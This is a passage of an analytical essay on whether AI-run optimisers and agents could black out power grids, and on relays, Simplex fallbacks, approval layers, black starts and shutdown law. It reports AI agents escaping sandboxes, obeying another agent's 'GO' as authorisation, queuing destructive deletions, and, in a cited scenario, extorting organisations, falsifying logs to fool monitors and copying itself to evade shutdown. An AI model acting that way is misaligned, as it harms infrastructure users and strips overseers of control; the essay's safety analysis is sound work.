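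If the automatic check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. The user, who has probably been doing something else, is then left with the cases that the automation could not resolve, much as Bainbridge described.

### Setting limits beforehand

An engineer might reply that people control a power grid by setting limits in advance, which is how the British figures above were set. In March 2025, NESO proposed reducing the minimum. NESO and then Ofgem held consultations, and Ofgem commissioned Bell's review. In December Ofgem refused the proposal and asked for better evidence, and the following May it approved the change. The decision took almost fifteen months and shortens the window in the battery example by less than half a second. NESO expects the change to save up to £96 million a year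 and will buy more fast-acting reserve to offset the added risk.

This reply defeats any version of the premise that requires people to act during an event to have control over it. But limits set beforehand only help with events that somebody considered. British rules list the failures that the grid has to withstand, and Bell, an independent expert, notes that such standards usually assume the remaining risk is small without assessing it. In January 2026 he recommended that the grid's managers investigate what happens when cheap electricity tariffs make large numbers of devices switch on together at the start of a trading period, which is the sort of event that the battery fleet would cause. He suggested small random delays as one remedy.

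Someone also has to enforce the limits. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. No software stopped orders when the account exceeded that amount, and the screen staff were watching did not display the limit.

### Slow systems and faster detection

Many parts of infrastructure change slowly enough for people to supervise. If the inlet to the water tank in the first section closes while the town draws 20 litres a second, the 400,000 litres in the tank will last about five and a half hours. Even on a power grid, an overhead line can often carry more than its normal limit for 20 minutes without getting dangerously hot, which Bell gives as an example of a problem operators can correct by hand. If a cost-minimising program causes this kind of trouble, operators have time to consult someone before they act.

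For slow systems, the fourth premise is therefore false unless people fail to notice the problem or cannot decide what to do. Both failures are common enough to matter. Knight's staff left warnings unread for 89 minutes. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A slow process can also be easier to overlook than a fast one, because no single reading looks alarming.

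AI can also speed up detection, as AI Impacts points out, and Anthropic gives an example from its own computers. A Claude agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person watching the session might have approved them.

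How much an AI alarm helps depends on what happens after it sounds. Suppose an operator normally needs 20 seconds to detect a problem, 60 to understand it, 30 to decide and 10 to act. Instant detection cuts the total from 120 seconds to 100, which makes no difference if the time available to prevent harm is three seconds or three hours. AI that also explains the fault and suggests a response could save much more time, but the operator then has less time to check whether the explanation is right. The AI can respond within three seconds only if it has authority to act alone. It may well use that authority better than a person could, but people would then have to supervise it too.

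Automatic checks can miss things too. Apollo Research wrote attacks meant to get past Anthropic's check, which missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. A check would probably help most before the system acts. In the battery example, a simple program without AI could add up the fleet's plan at six o'clock and compare the largest change with a limit, which would give people two hours to decide.

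### Dividing the work

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* rejects both full automation and a simple human override, and describes weaknesses in people as well as in AI. People can make better sense of a new kind of emergency than AI can, but stress narrows their attention and too much information slows them down. A supervisor with an override button would have to overcome these problems in the middle of an emergency.

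The paper sets out four modes of oversight. A system may run without people if its design keeps it safe and people would be too slow for the task, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. In steady operation, it may run under a supervisor who can interrupt it. For decisions such as how to restore service after a failure, it may have to wait for a person's approval. For crises, the paper recommends that people set the system's goals, its limits and the point at which it must escalate a decision.

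For the battery company, this could mean that software enforces a limit on every switch, an employee watches the evening's plan, and an engineer has to approve reconnecting the fleet after a blackout. The company and the grid operator would agree on the limit months earlier. This arrangement fits the evidence better than having a person approve every order, because it leaves people a few important decisions and does not rely on them during the three seconds when they cannot help. The paper also recommends regular exercises and simulator training, which would address Bainbridge's worry about fading skills.

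The paper makes a conceptual argument for its proposal and does not test it on a working system. The hardest practical problem is switching between modes. The paper assigns the prevention of cascading electrical failures to automation and the management of large failures to people, but the first task can turn into the second within seconds, as it did in Spain. If a person makes the switch, she needs time to notice and understand what has happened before she can take charge. If software makes it, the designers have to decide beforehand which signs should trigger it, and an unforeseen emergency may not produce those signs.

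## Whether built-in safeguards would stop it

A grid operator cannot react within three seconds, but a relay can act in a fraction of a second. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because people's slow reactions and the optimiser's goal matter much less if a device that works without the optimiser can limit the damage. The argument's fifth premise is that such safeguards fail.

### Relays and load shedding

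Automatic load shedding uses relays that measure the grid's frequency at their own terminals and disconnect whole neighbourhoods in stages. Suppose each stage disconnects 5 per cent of the demand on a 30,000-megawatt grid, or 1,500 megawatts. Two stages would disconnect 3,000 megawatts, more than enough to offset the battery fleet's 2,000-megawatt switch, and the relays would need no information about the batteries.

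Something similar happened in Britain on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, a large wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost together, and many small generators disconnected too. The grid operator put the total at nearly 1,900 megawatts, close to the size of the battery switch. When the frequency reached 48.8 hertz, relays cut off about 5 per cent of demand. The frequency returned to normal about five minutes after the strike, and all customers had power again within about 45 minutes. If the battery switch ended like that, it would be expensive but not a disaster, and the fifth premise would be false. The comparison is not exact, because the 2019 losses came over more than a minute, whereas the batteries would all switch at once.

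A frequency relay cannot detect what is on the circuit it disconnects. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 homes that each use 1 kilowatt. If each home also has a battery charging at 5 kilowatts, disconnecting the neighbourhood removes 6 megawatts of demand, which helps more than the planners expected. If the batteries are discharging at the same rate, the neighbourhood is sending 4 megawatts to the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse.

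Load shedding also works best when the original problem does not change. A failed power station stays off, but the battery program makes a new plan five minutes later. The shortage has pushed the price up, so the program orders the batteries to discharge. Two stages of load shedding have disconnected a tenth of the customers and a tenth of the batteries. While those customers are still cut off, the other 180,000 batteries swing the grid by 1,800 megawatts in the opposite direction. The grid now has too much power, the frequency rises, and some generators may disconnect to protect themselves. Power stations can reduce their output when the frequency rises, so this need not end badly, but the relays' designers probably did not plan for a problem that changes in response to load shedding.

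### Shutdown systems in industrial plants

Refineries, chemical works and some water plants have safety shutdown systems with their own sensors, computer and valves, separate from the controller that normally runs the plant. For the water tank in the first section, this could be a float switch near the rim that closes a second valve on the inlet. The switch would then keep the tank from flooding the street, whatever setpoint an optimiser wrote. International standards grade these systems by how often they may fail when needed. One common grade allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000.

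A shutdown system protects only against the hazards it has sensors for. For example, a float switch that stops a tank from overflowing would do nothing about an empty tank or contaminated water. The switch may also sit idle for years, and during that time a broken one looks the same as a working one.

In December 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, so the control room's reading stayed the same while the tank kept filling. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow. British investigators found that the switch could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. Petrol overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured 43 people.

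Engineers reply that operators have to test such devices regularly. If a switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the switch is not working 1 per cent of the time. If staff test it every five years, that rises to about 5 per cent.

### Limits and trading halts

A limit on range or rate checks the command rather than the condition of the equipment. The manufacturer could build the equivalent of the program's 200-megawatt limit into each battery, which would then refuse to change its power by more than 1 kilowatt every five minutes, whatever the company's servers told it. The UK Government's draft *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026) would require smart appliances to override any signal that would endanger people or property. A battery can detect that its own cells are too hot,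 but it has no direct way to detect that 199,999 other batteries have received the same command, so whoever sets the limit has to consider the whole fleet.

Since 2013, US exchanges have paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. A separate rule pauses the whole market for 15 minutes when an index of 500 large companies falls by 7 per cent, which happened four times in March 2020. The pauses are meant to give people time to find out whether a price is mistaken or reflects bad news, which the software cannot determine. An electricity grid has no equivalent safeguard, because pausing the supply would itself be a blackout.

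### Handing over to a simpler controller

Shutdown systems and relays usually work by stopping something. Engineers can also let an untrusted program run a process while proving, under stated assumptions, that it cannot push the process past a limit. The best-known design, Simplex, has three parts. An advanced controller, such as an optimiser or a learned program, normally runs the process and does not need to be verified. A simple, verified controller can keep the process safe but may do little else. A decision module checks the process at short intervals and gives control to the simple controller when waiting longer would be dangerous.

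It is hard to know when to switch to the simple controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the process safe from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 70 miles an hour one metre from a wall has not yet hit it, but braking cannot prevent the crash.

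Suppose the rim of the water tank is at 5 metres. The fully open inlet adds a net 20 litres a second, which raises the level by 0.2 millimetres a second, and the valve takes five minutes to close. The level could rise by up to 60 millimetres while it closes, so the last recoverable level with the valve fully open is 4.94 metres. If the decision module checks every 50 seconds, the level could rise another 10 millimetres between checks, so the module has to switch at 4.93 metres. A common way to set the threshold is to multiply the fastest possible change by the time between checks and subtract the result from the edge of the recoverable region, as here.

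This calculation does not depend on the advanced controller's goal, which could be to minimise the electricity bill, please a grader or flood the town. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that "any unverified, complex controller can be used" while the system stays inside the recoverable region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the design to learned controllers and describes it as separating capability from authority. The learned program proposes actions, but the checks determine whether it can carry them out.

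Simplex can also work when events move too fast for people to help. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops military jets from flying into the ground. The untrusted controller is often the human pilot, who may have passed out. The simple controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

The proof holds only if its numbers are correct. If the supply pressure rose and the inlet added a net 40 litres a second, the level could reach 4.95 metres before the next check and rise another 120 millimetres while the valve closed, so the tank would overflow. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee also requires the simple controller and the decision module to run correctly. If both run on the same computer as the optimiser, a crash could stop all three.

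*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) relaxes the requirement that the fallback controller be correct, because the decision module checks its plan before relying on it. When the advanced controller proposes a command, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that should make the process safe afterwards. If the two together pass the check, the module allows the command and stores the plan. If they fail, it follows the last plan that passed. The paper proves that this keeps the system safe, but the module needs an accurate model of the process and has to finish each check in time.

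The simple controller also needs a safe state to fall back on. Closing the tank's valve prevents a flood, but if the valve stayed closed while the town drew 20 litres a second, the tank would be empty in about seven hours. A battery fleet could fall back on holding its present power, but a full battery can discharge at 5 kilowatts for only two hours. A battery company would find it even harder to prove that a fallback is safe for the grid, because that depends on power stations and other fleets it does not control. Simplex therefore suits a single plant better than a network with many owners.

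### Slowing down near the limit

Simplex hands over control all at once, whereas a related method, the barrier condition, restricts commands more and more as the process approaches its limit. Write *h* for the safety margin, which in the tank is the distance between the water and the rim. The condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* × *h*

The margin may shrink no faster than *a* times its present size, where *a* is a number that the engineers choose.

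Suppose *a* is 0.001 per second and the valve responds immediately. At a depth of 4 metres the margin is 1 metre, so it may shrink by 1 millimetre a second. The inlet can raise the water by only 0.2 millimetres a second, so the condition has no effect until the depth reaches 4.8 metres. At 4.9 metres the margin may shrink by only 0.1 millimetres a second, so a filter between the optimiser and the valve cuts the net inflow to 10 litres a second. At the rim the permitted net inflow would be zero. The margin never falls below its starting value times e^(−*at*), which never reaches zero, so the tank cannot overflow. With a larger *a*, such as 0.01, the filter would not intervene until 4.98 metres, but there would be less room for a bad reading or a slow valve.

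The same idea could make home batteries safer without any communication between them. Each battery can measure the grid's frequency at its own connection, and could be required to reduce its charging as the frequency falls towards a limit. If 200,000 batteries then started charging together, the frequency would drop, and each battery would detect the drop and charge less, starting to correct it within a second or so. Grid operators would have to choose the response carefully, because a large fleet that reacts too strongly or too late can make the frequency swing up and down.

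### Random delays

A cheaper remedy is the random delay that British car chargers already have. Spreading the switching over ten minutes would turn the fleet's 2,000-megawatt step into a ramp of about 3.3 megawatts a second. The ramp would be nearly steady, because about 333 batteries would switch each second and that number would typically vary by about 18, or 0.18 megawatts.

That figure assumes every battery can keep discharging until its turn to charge. In the evening plan described earlier, the batteries start discharging at six and are empty by eight. They would all stop then, taking 1,000 megawatts off the grid at once, and the delay would spread out only the charging. Also adding a random delay at six would fix this, because the batteries would run out at different times. The steepest change would then be about 5 megawatts a second.

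Britain's delay rule for car chargers handles this correctly because it applies whenever charging would start or its rate would change. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* also require each charger to be able to delay charging by up to 30 minutes, and to let someone change that maximum remotely. In a later consultation, the UK Government reported that some companies had taken the owner's right to cancel a delay as permission to switch the delay feature off permanently, which defeats the rule's purpose.

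The draft appliance regulations would close that gap by restoring the delay after each cancellation. They would also extend it to most new smart home batteries from 31 December 2027. But the delay would not operate while a company was directly controlling the device, as one does with the battery fleet. The government reasons that such a company can spread out its own commands, and that a new licence will require it to do so without endangering the grid.

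According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), companies will need that licence from March 2028, if Parliament agrees. The department plans to exempt companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit and not to provide services to grid operators or electricity traders. The battery company might argue that it qualifies, since it tries to lower its customers' bills and provides no service to the grid. One proposed licence condition would make companies check how their instructions affect the wider electricity system. The exemption could therefore excuse the company from this check because its program's objective leaves out the grid. The government was still consulting on the wording in August 2026, so it may yet prevent this.

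The department does not intend to set specific technical requirements, even for licensed companies. It leaves these to the bodies that write the industry's codes, and those bodies have not yet drafted them. Some companies objected to having to sign up to the codes before knowing what they would require.

### An approval layer in a control room

An AI agent needs a different kind of limit, because its commands are not numbers that a device can keep within a range. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) describes a test on a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. A language model answered operators' questions by choosing from nine permitted tools, such as a program that calculates the effect of losing a line. Ordinary software checked every request from the model before it reached a tool.

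Three of the tools needed an operator's approval. When the model proposed using one, the software paused and showed the operator what the tool would do. Approval allowed one use of that tool, with those exact settings, and expired after five minutes. The operator had to approve the request through the control-room screen, so no chat message could count as approval. This would have blocked the agent that treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation in the Hugging Face incident.

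The approval rule held in all 590 runs of the main model, including runs in which a request falsely claimed authority or tried to reuse an old permission. The model proposed forbidden tools 15 times, and the software layer blocked every attempt. In a separate comparison without that layer, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The rules also held with three other models, which differed in how well they did the tasks. These results are good evidence that the safety came from the software layer rather than the model's good behaviour.

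Only 75 of the 590 runs involved an action that needed approval, and those actions were mild (one simulation and two forecasts, with no switching of real lines). A clean record over 75 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The better reason to trust the rule is that it is ordinary code, which engineers can read. Mylonas and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the layer, but OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes by finding flaws in this kind of software.

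A program played the operator and approved the proposals. In three runs, the model was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but proposed simulating the loss of only one. The approval layer correctly held these proposals for approval but could not detect the mistake. Such a layer guarantees that someone is asked about an action, but not that the action is safe. A real operator would have had to notice the mistake, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study failed to refuse a dangerous command.

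### Backups that share a fault

Engineers often use several safeguards in the hope that at least one will work. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 occasions. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 930 occasions.

On 25 July 2006 a short circuit near the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden sent a voltage surge into one of its reactors. The plant had four separate emergency power supplies, each with a diesel generator, but their battery-backed electronics shared the same design. The surge knocked out the electronics in two of the supplies. Their generators started but could not connect, because their controls depended on those electronics. The two working supplies were enough to keep the reactor safe, and after about 20 minutes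 staff connected the other two generators by hand.

The usual reply is to diversify, either by buying the backup from another manufacturer or by making it work on a different principle. Forsmark also supports the more basic reply that four supplies are better than two, since two of its four survived. But diversity is expensive, and it can disappear unnoticed. If a battery company's limit on sudden changes relied on the same AI forecast as its solver, one bad forecast could cause errors in both. A relay that only measures frequency would not depend on the forecast.

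### Safeguards that someone can change remotely

In 2017 attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers of its safety shutdown system. Those controllers had a physical key that could prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Triton then caused a fault, and the controllers failed safe by shutting the plant down, which led to the attack's discovery. A more careful attacker might have disabled the safety system without anyone noticing.

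One of the strongest defences against this scenario is a physical key, which no AI agent can turn from a server, however capable it is. But someone must then visit every device to change a setting, which is reasonable for a few hundred substations but not for 200,000 homes. The British charger rule therefore requires the maximum delay to be adjustable remotely, so an agent that gained control of the company's account might be able to shorten the delay before switching the fleet.

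Requiring a person to authorise changes does not help if that person has bad information. In a hypothetical example from *SoK*, a misled AI assistant's advice could lead to changes in a grid's protection settings. *SoK* proposes "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and a way to undo each change. For protection settings, having a second engineer check the calculation without the assistant would probably add more safety than another approval step.

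### Tripping that makes things worse

In the 2003 blackout, relays that worked as designed spread the failure. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the British power cut of 2019, though engineers have since corrected the problem. Many small generators had devices that disconnected them when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 hertz per second. These devices were meant to detect when a generator was cut off from the main grid, because it might then keep a line live that repair crews thought was dead. In 2019 the frequency changed quickly across the whole country, so some of the devices disconnected generators just when the grid needed them. Together with another type of device with the same purpose, they removed about 500 megawatts, more than a quarter of the total loss.

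Britain then paid the owners of small generators to raise their thresholds, in most cases to 1 hertz per second. On a grid with the minimum inertia described earlier, the battery fleet's switch would make the frequency fall at about 0.42 hertz per second, well above the old threshold and well below the new one. However, a less sensitive device may take longer to recognise that a generator really has been cut off.

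Trading halts can speed up the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. Many analysts thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading.

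### Safeguards built for a different emergency

US exchanges introduced the five-minute pauses after the flash crash of 2010, mainly for a share whose price no longer reflected its value. On 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening after a steep fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold many shares. Each pause worked as designed, but the designers had not planned for hundreds at once. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. With so many shares paused or not yet trading, they could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

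Load shedding had the same weakness in Spain in 2025, because it was designed for a shortage of power and the problem was high voltage. Engineers reply that every such failure leads to a correction. US exchanges changed how paused shares reopen, for example, and grid operators can simulate thousands of emergencies before choosing a setting. This reply is good where conditions change slowly, as they did for most of the history of power grids, but weaker where a company can use a software update to change what its equipment does. Ofgem and NESO took almost fifteen months to agree on one change to Britain's minimum inertia, and a battery company could easily double its fleet in that time.

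## Regaining control, and how severe the harm could be

Suppose the safeguards fail and the battery program's switch blacks out a whole region. The blackout would become a disaster only if the sixth premise also held, that people cannot restore control and service before the harm becomes severe. Even if the company stopped its program at once, engineers would need hours to restart the grid. An AI agent running on somebody else's computers would be much harder to stop.

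### Switching off a program in its own plant

A solver is easy to stop. Its owner knows which computer it runs on, and the solver cannot copy itself elsewhere or change a password. If the owner refuses to act, a regulator or a court knows whom to order.

Doing without the program can be harder than switching it off. When a grid operator switches off its dispatch program, every power station stays near its last setpoint while demand continues to change. On a 30,000-megawatt grid, demand might rise by 3,000 megawatts an hour in the early evening, or 50 megawatts a minute. Operators can phone the power stations and ask for more. If each call takes two minutes and adds 100 megawatts, one operator can just keep up and three can manage comfortably, though the power would cost more than it would with the program. Operators could not phone 200,000 homes, so a company that controls home batteries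 has to give them a simple rule to follow when no commands arrive, such as charging slowly overnight.

Shutting a system down can do more damage than the original fault. In May 2021 criminals got into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although it had no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. It began restarting the pipeline five days later, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel.

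### Running a system by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the operators' screens at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. They also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies had to operate parts of their networks by hand for months afterwards.

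This is good evidence that people can restore service before they regain control of the computers. But it helped that the attackers had targeted the substations that lower the voltage for local customers, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The high-voltage grid was still running, so the crews had a live supply to reconnect. They also had breakers they could close by hand, and they knew how. A utility that relied entirely on remote control might have needed much longer.

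Organisations can lose such skills even if no individual forgets anything. If a tenth of a control room's staff leave each year and their replacements never run the system by hand, after ten years only about a third of the staff will have run it by hand. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists lost skills and overdependence among the ways people could lose control by accident, without any AI system opposing them. Regular drills would prevent much of this, but a utility has to pay for them every year and may never need the skill.

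### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before they can generate anything. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Engineers call this a black start. Each of these stations powers a line, then some customers, then another station. This produces several small separate grids, called islands, which engineers enlarge and join.

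A small island can easily collapse if reconnected homes draw more power than expected. Suppose an island has 100 megawatts of spare generation, and engineers reconnect 20,000 homes that normally use 1 kilowatt each, expecting 20 megawatts of demand. If every home also has an empty battery that starts charging at 5 kilowatts, demand reaches 120 megawatts and the island collapses. After a blackout at eight in the evening, the fleet's batteries would all be empty and the program would try to charge them. The company would have to keep the program switched off, or let the restoration team control it, until the grid was strong again.

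The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Some of the first attempts at a black start (restarting the grid without outside power) failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, running by 15:30. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day, about 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

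Engineers there could draw on the rest of Europe's grid, which was still running, and protective relays had disconnected generators before the high voltage could damage them. The relays that spread a blackout can also shorten it, because they leave engineers with equipment that still works.

Other restarts have been slower. After the 2003 blackout, parts of the United States had no power for up to four days, and Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week. From the end of 2026, British rules require the grid operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

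Fully rehearsing a national black start would require blacking out the country, so engineers test individual stations and lines. A Digital Substation article on the official Iberian report calls for mandatory tests every three years and after significant changes to protection or voltage-control equipment. The February 2021 freeze in Texas showed why such tests matter. The grid came within minutes of total collapse, and more than half of the generators it would have relied on for a black start had problems.

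### Stopping an agent on somebody else's computers

An AI agent can keep running after the company it has harmed disconnects its own systems. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US officials could stop such an agent by cutting the electricity to the data centre where it runs. They treat this as the last of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

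| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
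| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | One missed connection could be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the data centre running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

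The study's main example is moderately severe. A medium-sized firm adapts a leading AI model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments from them disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the computers it runs on.

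Colgan and colleagues chose this moderate case because the law matters most there. If civilisation were threatened, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They conclude that in the moderate case neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site in such an emergency. A court order might eventually cut the power, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

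Even a fast order might not stop the computers, because backup power is meant to keep a data centre running through a power cut. Officials would also have to stop the backup generators or wait for the fuel to run out. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Besides the Virginia events of July 2024 and July 2026, Wharton lists a similar one in February 2025, which involved about 1,800 megawatts according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that the data centres stayed off the grid for hours after the 2024 event.

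Taking a data centre off the grid does not necessarily shut it down. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that a US emergency order from October 2026 allows large electricity users to be told to switch to backup power if necessary. That could free up electricity for other customers, but an agent inside the data centre could carry on working.

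The Brown study's finding applies only to the United States, and only to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other computers. Colgan and colleagues say that some agents seem able to do so. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be in many smaller, less visible places. The study does not cover ordinary system failures, where officials can order the system's owner to act. The battery solver is such a case, so the legal gap matters little for it.

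### Faster shutdown and its risks

Developers are trying to make the earlier responses faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the delay while a person decides, but they would not shut down a copy running on computers that OpenAI does not control.

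Some members of the US Congress want to require kill switches by law. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also describes a proposed system for reporting incidents within seven days, under which a government department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. Such reports would help officials learn from incidents but would come too late to stop most of them. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

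The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would itself cause a disaster. The risk of an outage is real, though "doomsday" is a strong word for it. A switch that stopped every copy of a model would also stop the copies that forecast electricity demand or help run hospitals, and an attacker who gained access to the switch could stop them on purpose. The risk is smaller if a switch stops one customer's agents at a time and every important service has a fallback that does not use the same model.

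### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues offer a way to compare the possible outcomes. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, and only two of those were about the disruption of infrastructure. They propose three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which they took from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation. They do not count deviations as loss of control.
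- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind, including both about infrastructure.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios, which all end in human extinction, are of this kind.

The cost of a blackout depends heavily on how long it lasts. Economists often estimate it from the value of lost load, which is how much customers lose for each megawatt-hour they need and cannot get. Stix and colleagues use $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour for long outages. At that rate, a complete blackout of a 30,000-megawatt grid costs $300 million to $450 million an hour and passes $1.4 billion in three to five hours. The battery program's mistake could therefore count as a deviation or a bounded loss of control, depending on how quickly engineers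 restarted the grid.

In one of the two infrastructure scenarios, AI systems that manage energy cause longer and longer blackouts, and some eventually block people from intervening. Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. The shortfall would be between 82 million and 246 million megawatt-hours and would cost $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, with a central estimate of $2.26 trillion.

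In the other scenario, an AI system built to defend computers locks out their administrators in pursuit of perfect security. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal. The $13.3 trillion estimate is the midpoint of two figures, each calculated by scaling the damage from a hurricane up to the whole United States. The more severe hurricane, Maria, did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 per cent of the island's yearly output. The same share of US output would be $25.4 trillion.

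These figures are very rough. Hurricanes destroy houses and roads, which a software failure would leave intact, so scaling up the cost of Maria probably gives too high a figure. The price of lost electricity in the blackout scenario is based on outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, people might adapt by buying generators, or they might run out of savings and medicine, so it is hard to say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

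Stix and colleagues also describe severity and persistence as separate qualities but use the same economic estimate for both. A short, very expensive failure could therefore get the same score as a long, cheaper one. This weakness matters for the sixth premise because only the long failure would show that people had trouble recovering.

### Deaths and costs in real blackouts

Recorded blackouts are better evidence, although their causes had nothing to do with AI.

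| Blackout | Who lost power | Time to restore it | Deaths | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | More than 50 million people | Up to 15.5 hours | 8 reported | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
| North America, 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days in parts of the US | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US |
| Texas, 2021 | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to about 4 days | 246 by the state's count | $80–130 billion |
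| Puerto Rico, from 2017 | Almost the whole island | About 11 months for the last customers | About 3,000 | $90 billion |

The figures for Texas and Puerto Rico include harm from the storms, so they overstate the harm from losing electricity. Even so, the number of people affected is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Far fewer people lost power in Texas than in Spain and Portugal, but they lost it for days in freezing weather, and many died of cold. The Iberian blackout happened on a spring day and lasted about ten hours for most people.

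Counting the deaths is difficult even after a short blackout. The figure of eight comes from *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* and covers only reported deaths. A comparison with normal death rates in Spain suggests about 147 extra deaths over three days, but the uncertainty range is from 35 fewer deaths than usual to 330 more. The increase is clearer among people aged 65 to 84, who had about 94 extra deaths.

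### Disputes over a modelled outage

No blackout on record has cut off a large part of the United States for weeks, so estimates of the cost come from models. The best known estimate is in *Business Blackout*, by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, as summarised by Insurance Journal, attackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C. People die, the water supply and transport fail in places, and the economy loses as much as $1 trillion.

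GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* gives a much lower figure for a blackout of similar extent. It estimates that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage, or about $140 per person per day. At the US average of about 31 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person per day, the prices that Stix and colleagues use would give two to three times as much.

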